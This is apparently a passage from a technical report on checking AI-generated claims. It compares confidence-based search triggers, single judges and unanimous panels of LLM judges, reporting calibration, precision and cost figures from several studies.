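The method in the second row of the table is meant to catch some of the confident errors that a single threshold would miss. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.235, which PCC lowered to 0.129. With GPT-4o, the full system's F1 scores on three sets of claims were 0.02 to 0.13 higher than those of FIRE, which uses stated confidence to decide when to search. PCC also did better than FIRE when it used FIRE's search module, so the improvement doesn't come only from better searching.

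The evidence for treating the mixed cases differently is weaker. In the paper's results table, narrow searches beat repeated searching in five of six comparisons. But the text reverses two of those results and concludes that broad searching is better when certainty is low and consistency is high.

The certainty score is also 1 whenever the two most probable tokens give the same verdict, even if the model is far from sure. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the certainty is 1.

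The explanations also add to the compute PCC needs. With three explanations on each side, the model writes seven texts before the system decides whether to search, so a single call to a second model might well take less compute. PCC also accepts a false answer if the model gives it with both high certainty and high consistency.

Another option is to look for a signal better suited to detecting disagreement. Yadav had a model answer several narrow questions about each online comment and measured how much the answers varied. This detected disagreement among human raters with an AUROC of 0.75, whereas the model's own confidence did not help. Nobody has shown that the method works for dissent among models, but the publisher could easily include it in step 2 of the fitting procedure.

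### Requiring unanimity

Where a mistake would have very serious consequences, the publisher could accept only answers that every model on a panel approves. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on SQL database queries. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, then judged all 492 queries. The researchers checked which queries were right by running each one on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a query written by a person.

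Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best committees of two or three approved nearly all the correct queries and somewhat fewer of the incorrect ones. Committees of four or five approved few incorrect queries but rejected many more correct ones, because each extra judge adds another chance of a veto. If five judges each wrongly reject 5% of correct queries, independently, the committee will approve only 77% of them.

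The choice of models for a committee mattered as much as their number, and the best committee for one model's queries was not always the best for another's. Ullah and Serwadda therefore recommend testing a committee on queries from the model that will write them. Their exact figures are uncertain because most of the six models answered almost every request correctly, leaving few incorrect queries to judge.

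*Theoria* (2026) used three methods to check solutions to very hard exam questions and counted how many answers each voting rule certified.

| Rule | Certified | Right | Precision | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one method approves | 140 | 125 | 89.3% | 75.7% |
| At least two approve | 109 | 102 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| All three approve | 67 | 65 | 97.0% | 36.2% |

Requiring unanimous approval instead of a majority removes five wrong answers and 37 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as sending a right one for review. Requiring a majority instead of any one approval has a better ratio, removing eight wrong answers and 23 right ones. These counts are small, and some of the "wrong" answers may be due to errors in the exam's answer key.

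Unanimity also requires more calls. A program can stop at the first rejection, but every accepted answer needs a call to each judge, which costs $0.10 for a panel of five at the publisher's price. Those five judgments provide less information than five independent opinions would, since *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that agreement between judges partly reflects their model families.

The publisher must also decide what happens after a veto. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired a small model trained to recognize entailment with each of three larger language models to check claims. When the two models agreed, they were right 78% to 91% of the time, more often than either was alone. The system labelled every disagreement "not enough evidence", so it gave that label to 64% to 72% of claims, although it was correct for only about 50%. In many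 of these disputes, one of the two models had the right answer. The publisher should therefore send a disputed claim to an editor or look for more evidence instead of printing "not enough evidence" as the verdict.
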